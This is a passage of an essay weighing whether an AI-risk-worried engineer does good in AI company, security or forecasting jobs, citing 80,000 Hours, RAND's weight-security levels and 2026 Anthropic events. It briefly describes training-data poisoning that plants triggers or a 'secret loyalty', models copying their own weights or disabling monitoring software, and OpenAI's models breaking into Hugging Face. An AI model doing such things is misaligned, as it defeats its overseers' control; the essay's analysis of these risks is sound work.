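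In his 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky responds to a different objection, that joining an AI company makes a person part of the race. He rejects the common assumption that every company would rather go slower and speeds up only because the others do. If that were true, worried people should refuse to take part, just as people shouldn't drop litter even though one wrapper makes little difference. But he says too many people in the industry don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. If Anthropic dropped out, he thinks, its rivals would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit.

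He expects that if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly. He would welcome the slowdown, but thinks staying away would do more harm than good.

Suppose worried people do 10% of capabilities research and transformative AI is five years away. If progress rises with the square root of labour, their departure would delay it by just over three months. If each month of delay cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, their departure would cut it by about 0.3 points. If each month cuts it by 0.56 points, as in the earlier reading of Amodei's hopes, the total would be about 1.8 points. Karnofsky's conclusion holds only if worried people do more good than that by working inside the companies.

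He sees three main ways they can. First, a frontier company can make safety measures practical enough for rivals to copy. One of his examples is Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's method for making it much harder to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Anthropic had to do a lot of work to make the method effective, and then more to make it practical for other companies. Second, a company can attract staff by being responsible, which pushes rivals to compete on responsibility too. Third, it can tell the public what its models do in testing and in use.

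Karnofsky and Carlsmith both have conflicts of interest. Wiblin said Karnofsky's family has a stake in Anthropic worth tens, possibly hundreds, of millions of dollars. Karnofsky called the concern legitimate and said people shouldn't trust what company staff say, including what he says. He also thinks he gives up less than most people would by joining a company, because nobody would see him as neutral even if he worked for a nonprofit. Carlsmith has accepted Anthropic shares for now and needs the company's approval to publish anything about his work there, though he can write freely on other subjects.

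These conflicts don't affect all their claims equally. Both men say their employer's industry could destroy humanity, which is awkward for a shareholder to say. Their belief that joining helps is much more convenient for them, so it needs more support from outside the company.

### The case against joining

Remmelt Ellen, a critic of the AI companies, thinks even safety researchers do net harm there. Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, gives four reasons:

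1. Safety researchers can't catch up while other engineers keep making models more complex and connecting them to more of the world.
2. Safety work helps companies turn models into products, and research on dangerous abilities can give other people ideas for building them.
3. Competition changes a company's priorities, and managers can then tell safety staff to do something else.
4. A safety team makes a company look responsible, which helps it recruit idealists, lobby politicians and win customers.

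Owen Cotton-Barratt, a philosopher who replied to the post, thought the first and third reasons made the jobs less useful without making them harmful. Remmelt answered that the first reason matters because of the fourth. If safety work achieves almost nothing, its main effect is to reassure people who might otherwise have restricted the company.

Suppose a safety team makes a company 10% less dangerous for each year that it operates without restrictions. The team reduces the total danger unless its reassuring effect lets the company operate that way for more than 11% longer. If the team makes the company only 1% less dangerous, operating about 1% longer cancels the benefit. The argument therefore depends heavily on how little safety research achieves.

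Cotton-Barratt accepted the argument's logic but doubted its premise. Imperfect methods might work long enough for AI systems to help with the remaining research. Investors and regulators probably can't tell a strong safety team from a weak one, so weakening the team wouldn't make them much more suspicious. A team that monitors dangerous abilities might even make the company look less safe. He added that the argument seems to imply that AI companies should spend less on safety, and he wanted much better evidence before believing that.

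The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models somewhat supports the first reason, but one incident can't show that safety methods will never catch up.

Mowshowitz makes a narrower objection in 80,000 Hours' *Zvi Mowshowitz on sleeping on sleeper agents*. He thinks safety work at an AI company is perfectly reasonable if the applicant has checked that the work is real and won't end up advancing capabilities. But he rejects career capital and influence over the company's outlook as reasons to take a job directly building more powerful models. He estimates that only hundreds of people, or perhaps the low thousands, do that work. If he is right, each speeds up AI considerably more than Expert 8 estimated. He adds that people who need AI experience can get it in plenty of places that don't advance the frontier.

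Mowshowitz called the 80,000 Hours guidelines "very wrong" on this point, but his position is fairly close to theirs. 80,000 Hours is wary of taking a harmful job for the sake of later benefits, because people can use the same reasoning to justify unethical actions. It advises people to look hard for another way to gain the skills first, but it doesn't say that nobody should ever take such a job. Both would probably accept the engineer taking the honesty project but advise her against the model-training job, unless she had an unusually good reason to take it.

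### Who is left if cautious people refuse

If only worried people turn these jobs down, unworried people will fill them. Suppose 10,000 people are qualified and 2,000 of them are worried. A company that hires 1,000 of the qualified people at random will get about 200 worried employees. If half of the worried people refuse to apply, it will get about 111, and if nine in ten refuse, about 24.

Derek Shiller, who also replied to Remmelt, thought worried employees could be useful even without much power, because they can keep track of what the company is doing and be in place if its internal politics change. Capabilities researchers might take the risks more seriously if they had lunch every day with someone who worried about them. Employees can also expose reckless behaviour that outsiders never see. Remmelt said this last point was the crux for him. He would have some hope for safety staff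 if they exposed bad practices, but wondered when they would start if they hadn't already.

The selection argument is about what a group should do, so it gives the engineer only a small reason to join. In a company of 1,000 people, she raises the share of worried staff by 0.1 percentage points. It also matters where the worried people work, since 24 who help decide on releases could easily have more influence than 200 spread across the company.

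The usual advice, which 80,000 Hours mostly gives, is for people worried about AI risk to take only safety and security jobs. If they follow it, people who aren't worried will train the models and run the business. Daily contact between teams might help a little. Mowshowitz would presumably accept this outcome, because he thinks training the models is itself the main harm.

The advice to choose a trustworthy company has a similar side effect. Worried people gather at the company that looks most careful, and its rivals get fewer of them. Carlsmith concedes that Anthropic may already be taking too much of the field's talent. He worries that this could lead to groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company, and leave the field too dependent on one employer. He joined anyway because he thought his particular work would be more useful there. If the selection argument were the only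 consideration, the engineer might do more good at a less careful company, provided its managers would let her do real safety work.

### Whether employees change what companies do

In autumn 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how powerful employees can be. The nonprofit board that controlled the company fired Sam Altman for allegedly being dishonest. After employees threatened to leave, Altman regained control and replaced the board. According to 80,000 Hours, he had appeared willing to take the staff to Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit mission wouldn't have bound them.

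The employees reversed one of the most important decisions a board can make, but that board was supposed to hold the company to its mission. Staff power therefore reduces risk only if enough of the staff want to reduce it. This supports the selection argument, although a handful of worried employees could hardly have made the same threat.

Smaller groups at OpenAI had less success. Senior members of the superalignment team resigned without getting the computing power OpenAI had promised them. Seven employees had already left in 2021, partly over differences about safety, and founded Anthropic. Their departure gave OpenAI a rival that took safety more seriously, but also added another company to the race.

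80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives a more encouraging example. It reports that OpenAI employees objected publicly and privately to the company's political activities, and that OpenAI responded with "meaningful clarifications and commitments". However, the page urges company staff to use their influence, so 80,000 Hours has good reason to mention successes there. Political activities are also easier to change than the pace of research.

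Speaking out has done less to change the pace of AI development. Karnofsky says he constantly tells people that the situation is terrifying and that the world would probably pause development if everyone thought as he does, but he hasn't noticed much effect.

This evidence is thin. Most of it comes from one company, and an employee who quietly talks a manager out of a bad idea leaves no public record. The evidence fits 80,000 Hours' advice to treat influence over a company's culture as a bonus rather than a main reason to join. 80,000 Hours also thinks colleagues listen much more to critics who are very good at their jobs. A safety researcher can earn that respect by doing useful safety work, but someone on the model-training team has to earn it by speeding up AI.

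### Anthropic in 2026

An employer can also change after someone joins. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its responsible scaling policy and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit headed by Dan Hendrycks, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

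The signatories say Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while racing to achieve it first. They also say the company has weakened its safety pledges and uses its safety branding to attract investors, employees and the public. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers also accuse Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

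*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement has more than 1,000 signatories. They include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but also Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of the rival company xAI. The list is poor evidence that safety experts agree, since some signatories want less caution and others have competing businesses. The statement also says Anthropic's rivals are in the same race and doesn't say that Anthropic is more dangerous than they are, so someone could agree with all of it and still think a safety researcher does good at Anthropic.

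Seven months before Anthropic dropped its fixed promise to pause, Karnofsky argued against such promises. Much of his job was thinking about how to revise the scaling policy, but he was speaking only for himself. He said he would want to stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve. It might persuade governments to regulate or other companies to stop, or rivals might dismiss it and carry on. Amodei's later call for a joint slowdown fits that view.

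This is a reasonable argument against promising to pause alone whatever the circumstances. But it leaves the decision until stopping would cost the company most. Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so stopping would now disappoint many more investors. In 2025, Carlsmith was already wary of any case for the company that relied on it accepting crippling commercial losses. He thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race by itself, and he wished he were more confident that it would.

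The February decision matters more to an employee the more she had relied on the promise. Suppose she thinks each unit of Anthropic's success is worth +3 if the company would stop when it needed to, and −1 if it wouldn't. If she gives it a 40% chance of stopping, success is worth +0.6 on average. If the decision lowers her estimate to 10%, success is worth −0.6. With the scores in the earlier table, the safety research job falls from 8.4 to 3.6 and is still worth doing, while the communications job falls from +3 to −3. Someone who never believed the promise would have no reason to change her mind about either job.

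The decision doesn't show that cautious staff had no influence, because some of them may have agreed with it. Karnofsky's reasoning points that way.

The episode is also a partial test of Remmelt's claim that safety work mainly reassures people. Prominent scientists attacked Anthropic despite its safety research, but investors still bought its shares in the largest public offering on record.

### The dispute over the job board

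80,000 Hours also runs a job board, which reaches people who may never read the company review. It described the board's listings as handpicked to help people tackle the world's most pressing problems. In May 2023 Remmelt complained privately that the board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic that had little to do with safety, including IT support, product management and a "prompt engineer and librarian". He suspected that more than half of the board's readers knew little about the companies' records.

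After a critic published a complaint in February 2024, Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied that working at an AI company could be the best step for some readers, even in a non-safety role. His colleague Conor Barnes removed one listing, for a prompt engineering job. The companies' listings had also accidentally lost their links to the review, and Barnes restored them.

The dispute grew after the departures from OpenAI that spring. Raemon (2024), in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, accused OpenAI of being manipulative and reckless, and of failing to prioritise meaningful safety work. Raemon also opposed advertising jobs at Anthropic, but thought the case was less clear. The job board's manager answered that 80,000 Hours had lost confidence in OpenAI's priorities and now listed only OpenAI's security and direct safety jobs. He said that listing a job didn't mean endorsing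 the employer. Even a reckless company would want to stop rivals from stealing its models, he argued, and preventing such theft was good for the world.

Critics thought readers would take a job listing as an endorsement, whatever 80,000 Hours intended. One gave a typical OpenAI "safety" job a 55% chance of having much to do with catastrophic risk, and a 25% chance of doing more good than harm. If the possible good and harm are equally large, such a job does harm on average. Another critic accepted that some people should take these jobs, but thought they needed more knowledge and skill than a public job board could select for.

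80,000 Hours staff have since said that they don't list capabilities jobs at frontier companies. They also won't list a harmful job in the hope that a reader would do less harm than whoever else might take it. But they might list a job where the average recruit would do harm, if they expected their own readers to do good.

That exception depends on who the readers are. In July 2026, the manager of 80,000 Hours' job board announced in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* that it would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. He thinks transformative AI could plausibly arrive within five years, and expects the board's AI-focused audience to grow as the public becomes more interested. He announced no change to the listings for jobs at AI companies.

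Newcomers will probably know less about these employers than the readers 80,000 Hours had in mind, so they will depend more on the warnings beside each job. In 2024 the main warning was a link to the company review. 80,000 Hours last substantially updated that review 18 months before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

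## Information security roles

80,000 Hours kept listing OpenAI's security jobs after losing confidence in the company's priorities, because it guesses that securing powerful AI systems does good no matter how responsible the company is. If that is right, a security engineer can take a job protecting a company's models without first deciding whether she wants the company to succeed.

### What security staff protect

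Most of the concern is about model weights, because whoever copies them can run the model without training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the nonprofit research organisation RAND, gives a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4 and a rough cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) for running a model of that kind. A thief could therefore generate almost 12 trillion words for what the training cost. The thief could also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

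Training methods are harder to protect than model weights. Weights take up terabytes, so a company has some chance of noticing when someone transfers them out. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and that someone can give one away in a brief conversation. A rival that learns a method still has to pay for its own training run, but it may catch up much sooner.

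Tampering with an AI system may do more harm than copying it. 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, its current guide to these careers, describes attackers who plant harmful examples in training data. The resulting model might misbehave whenever it meets a certain trigger, or have a "secret loyalty" that makes it work towards the attacker's goals. The attacker could also be an AI system with bad goals. Companies increasingly use models to build later models, so security specialists also try to stop a model from copying its own weights or disabling the software that monitors it.

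### The case for the job

In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy, argued that theft would make races between AI projects hastier and make it more likely that malicious or careless people deployed transformative AI first. They estimated that 3 to 15 security experts could find work focused on catastrophic risks at the time, and thought there would probably be demand for more than 25 within ten years.

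Karnofsky made a fuller case in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). He said that whichever AI risk people worry about, they shouldn't want just anyone to be able to steal a system and retrain it. He called security "quite robustly important" and thought people worried about AI had neglected it. When Open Philanthropy tried to hire a security specialist, he asked one professional to look out for candidates. The professional laughed, because everyone good already had a well-paid, interesting job.

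In the same year, 80,000 Hours' *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* gave another reason: people who never find a high-impact job still end up with valuable skills. This lowers the engineer's own career risk but doesn't reduce any risk the work poses to other people.

The argument for taking the rival's offer has three premises:

1. A catastrophe is more likely if someone steals the company's AI systems or tampers with them.
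2. Hiring her makes theft or tampering less likely, or at least delays it.
3. The side effects of better security do less harm than this does good.

For 80,000 Hours' guess to be right, all three have to hold at careless companies as well as careful ones.

Theft of a model usually adds to the danger, even if the first owner is reckless, because it gives a second owner the model without taking it away from the first. The exception is when a company publishes its model's weights, because then nobody needs to steal them.

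Another benefit of preventing theft does depend on how much the company cares about safety. AI Lab Watch argues that if thieves can immediately take an AI system that greatly speeds up research, its developer can't give safety much priority without falling behind. Good security gives the developer time to work on safety, but a careless company would probably use that time for something else.

### RAND's security levels

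Whether a security engineer makes theft less likely depends on the attacker. RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable kind of attacker than the one before.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
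| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disgruntled employees | Software that makes weights hard to copy, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights cut off from outside networks except in production, eight layers |

RAND lists 38 ways to get at weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff, and warns that strong protection against one doesn't make up for weak protection against another. Suppose attackers have ten independent ways in, each with a 10% chance of success, so the chance that at least one works is 65%. If the engineer halves the chance for one, the total falls only to 63%. If she halves all ten by improving something they all depend on, it falls to 40%. RAND's experts disagreed about many measures, but they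 overwhelmingly agreed that this kind of shared infrastructure is important.

They disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 wasn't yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard for reaching SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

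*Implications of the AI security gap* describes one obstacle to SL5. A company at that level could use only software that it wrote itself or got from an extremely reliable supplier, but AI researchers use a huge number of tools, many of them maintained by independent developers. Writing replacements could backfire, because new internal tools get much less use than popular public ones and so tend to have more undiscovered flaws.

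AI companies are well short of SL5. AI Lab Watch compared their 2025 policies and found that they planned only SL3 or SL4 for powerful AI. It thought OpenAI's "High" standard sounded like SL2 or slightly better. Google DeepMind recommended SL2 to SL4, depending on what a model could do, but the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates AI companies, noted that DeepMind didn't specify the measures. Anthropic said it had met its own ASL-3 standard, which is meant to stop most attackers. The standard doesn't cover some insiders, or state programmes that specifically target Anthropic.

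In 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly SL3, though it credited Anthropic with a few measures closer to SL4. It also listed recent security lapses at Anthropic. In March 2026 the company accidentally revealed information about its unreleased Mythos model and then exposed source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. In April unauthorised users reached Mythos through a contractor's access.

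These ratings are rough because companies have no easy way to prove how secure they are. They may also be too high. Lisa Thiergart said in a talk, *Security*, that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which does not meet even SL2.

The gap leaves the engineer plenty to do, but a determined state might still steal the model despite her work. In the interview, Wiblin suggested that even if security raised the cost of stealing a model to $1 billion, a state could easily pay, so the extra security might only give false comfort. Karnofsky replied that difficult operations often fail, take months and risk discovery. For example, a rival that is a year behind could catch up by stealing the best model today. If better security delayed the theft by six months, the leader might already have a better model by the time the rival got this one.

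The second premise also depends on who would get the job otherwise. Zabel and Muehlhauser thought a member of a security team could do a lot of good if they were better than their replacement or understood AI risk better. 80,000 Hours says security skills are much harder to pick up than the necessary knowledge of AI, so the work suits experienced security professionals best. The engineer writes software, so if she takes a place that a specialist would have filled, she could leave the rival's models easier to steal. If the post would otherwise stay empty, she only has to make the models harder to steal than they would be with no one in it.

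### Protecting the company's lead

The earlier scoring of jobs at an AI company gave security 6 points for direct benefit and 1 for contribution to the company's success. The second score may be too low, because preventing model theft helps a company keep its customers and its lead. If the contribution is 4, the job's net score is +2 if each unit of success does one unit of harm, but −2 if each does two units of harm.

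Better security may also encourage other people to race. Jordan argues in *Peter Jordan's quick takes* that if anyone could steal any model, nobody could profit from building artificial general intelligence, so only philanthropists would pay for it. But if models were impossible to steal, whoever got there first could dominate everyone else, which would create a huge incentive to race. He thinks each step towards better security makes racing more attractive.

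Better security can give an AI company reason to spend more on being first, because its model is less likely to be stolen. Suppose being first is worth 100 to the company if it keeps its lead and 20 if its model is stolen. With a 60% chance of theft, being first is worth 52 on average. Cutting that chance to 30% raises the average to 76. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* applies the same reasoning to rival countries, but doesn't claim that the effect is likely or that security does net harm.

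Theft also speeds up races, because the thief catches up without doing the work and the company it robbed has to hurry to get ahead again. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, but one hire probably makes little difference to investment. Anthropic's share sale set a record while companies were still far below SL5, so investors don't seem to be waiting for better security.

Strict security can also slow a company's research and product releases. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that this will happen to a company that tightens security dramatically on its own. Under the rule against speeding up AI, slower research counts in the job's favour. Some of RAND's experts wanted to let a few dozen people at most use the weights, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable.

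But companies avoid strict security for the same reason. AI Lab Watch thinks they won't adopt SL5 unless their rivals do too. Brundage suggests sharing the cost of research into better methods. If the engineer helped make strict security cheaper, more companies would use it, though it would slow each of them less. That is probably a good trade, because security measures don't slow companies down or prevent theft if nobody adopts them.

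### Secrecy

Security can also keep information from people who ought to know what a company is doing. RAND's measures for SL4 include banning unauthorised devices, occasionally testing employees' integrity and putting leak prevention ahead of the organisation's other goals. These measures could catch an employee who wanted to warn outsiders about a dangerous model as easily as one who wanted to sell it, even if the law protected the whistleblower.

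*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the most dangerous models are probably ones the public never sees. Companies keep versions without safeguards to use in testing, and they train some models to misbehave so that researchers can study them. These models get little or no outside scrutiny. The essay recommends that companies protect them first, which makes sense because they would be especially useful to a thief. But protecting them without also allowing outside scrutiny makes it easier for a company to hide a reckless project.

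Outsiders can examine a model without getting a copy of it. *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists assessing a model's security among the tasks an independent evaluator might do. An engineer who builds a secure way for evaluators to work with a model reduces both the risk of theft and the amount of secrecy.

Some security jobs are meant to expose secret projects. 80,000 Hours recommends work on tracking AI chips and checking how others use them. If China and the United States agreed to pause AI development, each would need a way to confirm that the other had stopped. An engineer worried about secrecy might therefore prefer one of these jobs to guarding a company's model weights.

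### Who controls the protected model

Karnofsky's case depends on the people with good values controlling more of the most powerful systems. In the same interview, he said he would still find it very scary if AI systems did exactly what people wanted, because whoever was ahead or least cautious could gain a lot of power and might be "someone really bad". 80,000 Hours also accepts that whoever controls a secure and obedient AI system could use it to seize power globally.

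Suppose the theft of a model would add 2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, while its owner's exclusive control would add 1 point if the owner is fairly responsible and 3 if not. If theft completely removed the danger from exclusive control, preventing theft would lower the risk by 1 point at the responsible company and *raise* it by 1 point at the other.

But theft is a poor way to share power, because the model goes to criminals or a foreign government rather than to a court or the public. If theft removed only a third of the danger from exclusive control, preventing it would lower the risk by about 1.7 points at the responsible company and 1 point at the other. 80,000 Hours' guess is therefore reasonable, but it can fail when the owner is dangerous enough and the thief would act as a real check on them, so guarding weights isn't strictly robustly positive.

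Protection against tampering is easier to defend on this point. If the checks apply to executives as well as junior staff, they make it harder for anyone inside the company to give a model a secret loyalty. The engineer could ask the rival whether its chief executive can bypass these checks.

The highest security levels may also give governments more power over AI. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* concludes that companies probably need government expertise and help with incentives, but that government involvement also carries risks. In 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to disable Fable, a public version of Mythos, a few days after its release, citing national security.

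Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* agrees that companies shouldn't decide alone how to deploy models like Mythos, but it criticises the White House for intervening without specific legal authority or clear thresholds. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* adds that treating access to frontier models as a security matter gives most people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington little say.

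### Permission to build riskier models

A company may feel free to build a more dangerous model once it thinks it can keep that model secure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers 12 companies whose policies require new safeguards, including better security for model weights, when models reach certain levels of capability. If security is the last safeguard missing, a security engineer could help her employer move on to a riskier model. This resembles the "dangerous valley" that Guest and colleagues describe, where a system is safe enough to be released but not safe enough for the release to be good.

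Karnofsky doubts that better security staff would make leaders complacent. He thinks that if a company had many excellent specialists who all said its model wasn't safe from theft, people would feel less secure than they do now.

There is also some evidence that weak security doesn't hold companies back much. The OpenAI and Anthropic policies that AI Lab Watch examined allowed each company to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without similar ones, and Google DeepMind made its safeguards partly dependent on what others did. Anthropic also added the exclusion for some insiders to its ASL-3 standard at the last minute. AI Lab Watch presumes it did so because it had to meet the standard and couldn't meet the old version. If companies relax a standard when they can't meet it, an engineer who helps them meet it doesn't make the next model arrive much sooner.

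That would change if the standard were law. In 2023 Karnofsky suggested that governments license very large training runs and perhaps make minimum security a condition of the licence. Security staff could then speed up AI directly by helping their employer get its licence sooner. They would also make the resulting model harder to steal, so the job might still do good overall.

### Three jobs for the same engineer

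Suppose the rival lets the engineer choose between guarding model weights, protecting its business systems, and using AI to find flaws in widely used software. The last two involve different risks from guarding weights.

In October 2026 Cathedral, a security startup, told Anthropic that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in other firms' software. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents got into sales, human resources and IT systems. According to Crónica Viva's *Agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), they reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Anthropic said the agents hadn't compromised its model weights, source code or users' conversations. It added that it had detected some of the activity through its monitoring before Cathedral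 reported it, and that Cathedral had exaggerated the implications for national security.

If Anthropic's account is right, someone can break into a company's business systems without reaching its model weights. That supports 80,000 Hours' view that conventional security work is useful but less important than protecting powerful AI. Conventional work is also less neglected, since every large company needs it. Alex Stamos, the security chief at another AI company, said that connecting outside applications to corporate systems was already a huge problem for everyone.

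But the two jobs overlap. Training methods can leak through meeting transcripts and internal messages, the kind of material Cathedral's agents reached. The business-systems job would be more valuable if the rival's researchers discussed their methods on those systems, and less valuable if she spent most of her time protecting the sales department.

Finding and repairing software flaws protects the public even if the company behind the AI model used is irresponsible. Security researchers at Mozilla felt "vertigo" when they tried Anthropic's Mythos model on the Firefox browser's code, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How a shadow AI tool transfixed Washington* (2026). Anthropic delayed Mythos's release and worked with a few partners to repair flaws in critical systems first.

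The danger is that attackers learn of a flaw before everyone has fixed it. RAND gives the example of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, widely used software for encrypting internet traffic. Attackers had reportedly exploited it for months before it was publicly disclosed in 2014, and many systems remained open to attack long after a fix was available. A later breach at LastPass, which stores people's passwords, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years.

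Suppose a successful attack on a flaw would do 100 units of harm, and attackers have a 20% chance of discovering it themselves, so the expected harm is 20. If the engineer finds the flaw first and there is a 5% chance that attackers use it before people install the fix, the expected harm falls to 5. If attackers had only a 3% chance of discovering it, her work would raise the expected harm from 3 to 5.

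AI increases both chances. Attackers can use it to search for flaws, which makes it more useful to find them first, and to exploit a leak faster. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between discovering a flaw and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. The engineer would therefore do the most good by working on flaws that other people are likely to find soon and that the software's developers can fix quickly.

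Some flaws take much longer to fix. Suppose the engineer's team used AI to find a weakness in an encryption method that much of the internet relied on, and replacing the method would take years. A public warning would give other organisations a reason to switch sooner, but attackers would also learn where to look. If the company told only its own government, the two of them would know about a weakness in everyone else's security, so even defensive work can concentrate power.

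The flaw-finding job could also turn into capabilities work. Using an existing model to repair a browser makes the browser safer, but training the next model to find flaws more reliably also makes it better at attacking, and its skill at analysing code may carry over to AI research. RUSI also worries that attention to frontier AI may distract people from basic measures such as checking the software they buy. Cathedral's agents got into Anthropic's systems through software from other firms.

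| Job | Who benefits most | How it is most likely to backfire |
|---|---|---|
| Guarding weights | Everyone a thief might harm, and the company | It protects a dangerous owner's exclusive control |
| Protecting business systems | The company and its staff | It mainly helps the company succeed |
| Finding flaws with AI | Everyone who uses the software | Attackers learn of a flaw before people fix it |

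If the engineer distrusts the rival, finding flaws is probably the best of the three, as long as she reports them to the software's developers and doesn't help train models to attack. Guarding weights could do more good if the company's models are close to being dangerous, but it requires experience she may not have. Protecting business systems would give her some of that experience. She could also get it at a bank or hospital, where she wouldn't be helping an AI company grow.

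## Forecasting roles

At the forecasting institute, the engineer would estimate how fast AI is progressing. That looks safer than any of those security jobs because she wouldn't build a model, protect one or look for flaws that attackers could use. But a forecast reduces risk only if it changes what people do, and once the institute publishes it, she can't choose who acts on it.

### What AI forecasters do

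Some forecasters mainly collect data. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, publishes figures on chip sales, data centres, AI companies and the abilities of new models.

Others ask people for predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others every month, along with *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert's best guess for the year is 2050.

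Prediction contests reward accuracy with money. Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results* describes a contest in which makers of AI forecasting programs competed for $50,000 on 297 questions. Ten professional human forecasters answered 99 of the same questions for comparison. Scenario writers instead describe one possible future in detail, so that readers can see how events might fit together.

METR measures how long a task AI can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

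1. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.
4. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is one half.

The curve gives a success rate of 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the horizon, and *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a two-hour horizon and *k* = 1, the agent succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones. The horizon measures difficulty by how long a person would take, and an agent usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster.

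METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that horizons have doubled about every 196 days over the whole period it covers, but about every 131 days since 2023. The first rate multiplies horizons by 3.6 a year and the second by almost seven.

### How a forecast could reduce risk

Suppose AI has a 12-hour horizon, and a government wants new safety rules in force before the horizon reaches a month of work, or 160 hours. The horizon must double about 3.7 times to get there, which gives the government 16 months at the faster rate and two years at the slower one. If the rules take 18 months to write, they will be two months late in the first case and six months early in the second. A forecaster who could say which rate to expect would be very useful.

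METR's trend isn't yet strong enough evidence to rely on that heavily. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can score most of the answers, while most jobs involve other people and unclear goals. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks. It also says its human completion times are like those of a new hire unfamiliar with the project, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can replace a day of an experienced employee's work.

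Equal multiples may not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The measurements have also become noisier. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, ran from about 5 to 66 hours. At the faster doubling rate, that range covers almost 16 months of progress. METR warned in May that its suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes the models' abilities as increasingly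 hard to measure.

### Investors and developers

An investor can use the same trend to estimate when companies will be able to sell AI that does a month of programming work, and invest in chips or AI companies before then. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's superalignment team, did something similar. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 was strikingly plausible, and he also founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

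Developers find forecasters' work useful too. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to write a mathematics benchmark and then commissioned harder problems. But nobody has measured how much extra investment in AI such data attracts. METR's chart is only one of many reasons to invest, and companies' revenues and the models themselves probably matter more to investors.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

That benchmark was FrontierMath, a set of new, unpublished problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2% of them, up from a previous record of 2%. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* notes that the company used the result in its marketing.

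OpenAI's funding became public the same day. More than 60 mathematicians had written the problems, and a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that Epoch hadn't told them about the funding. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure.

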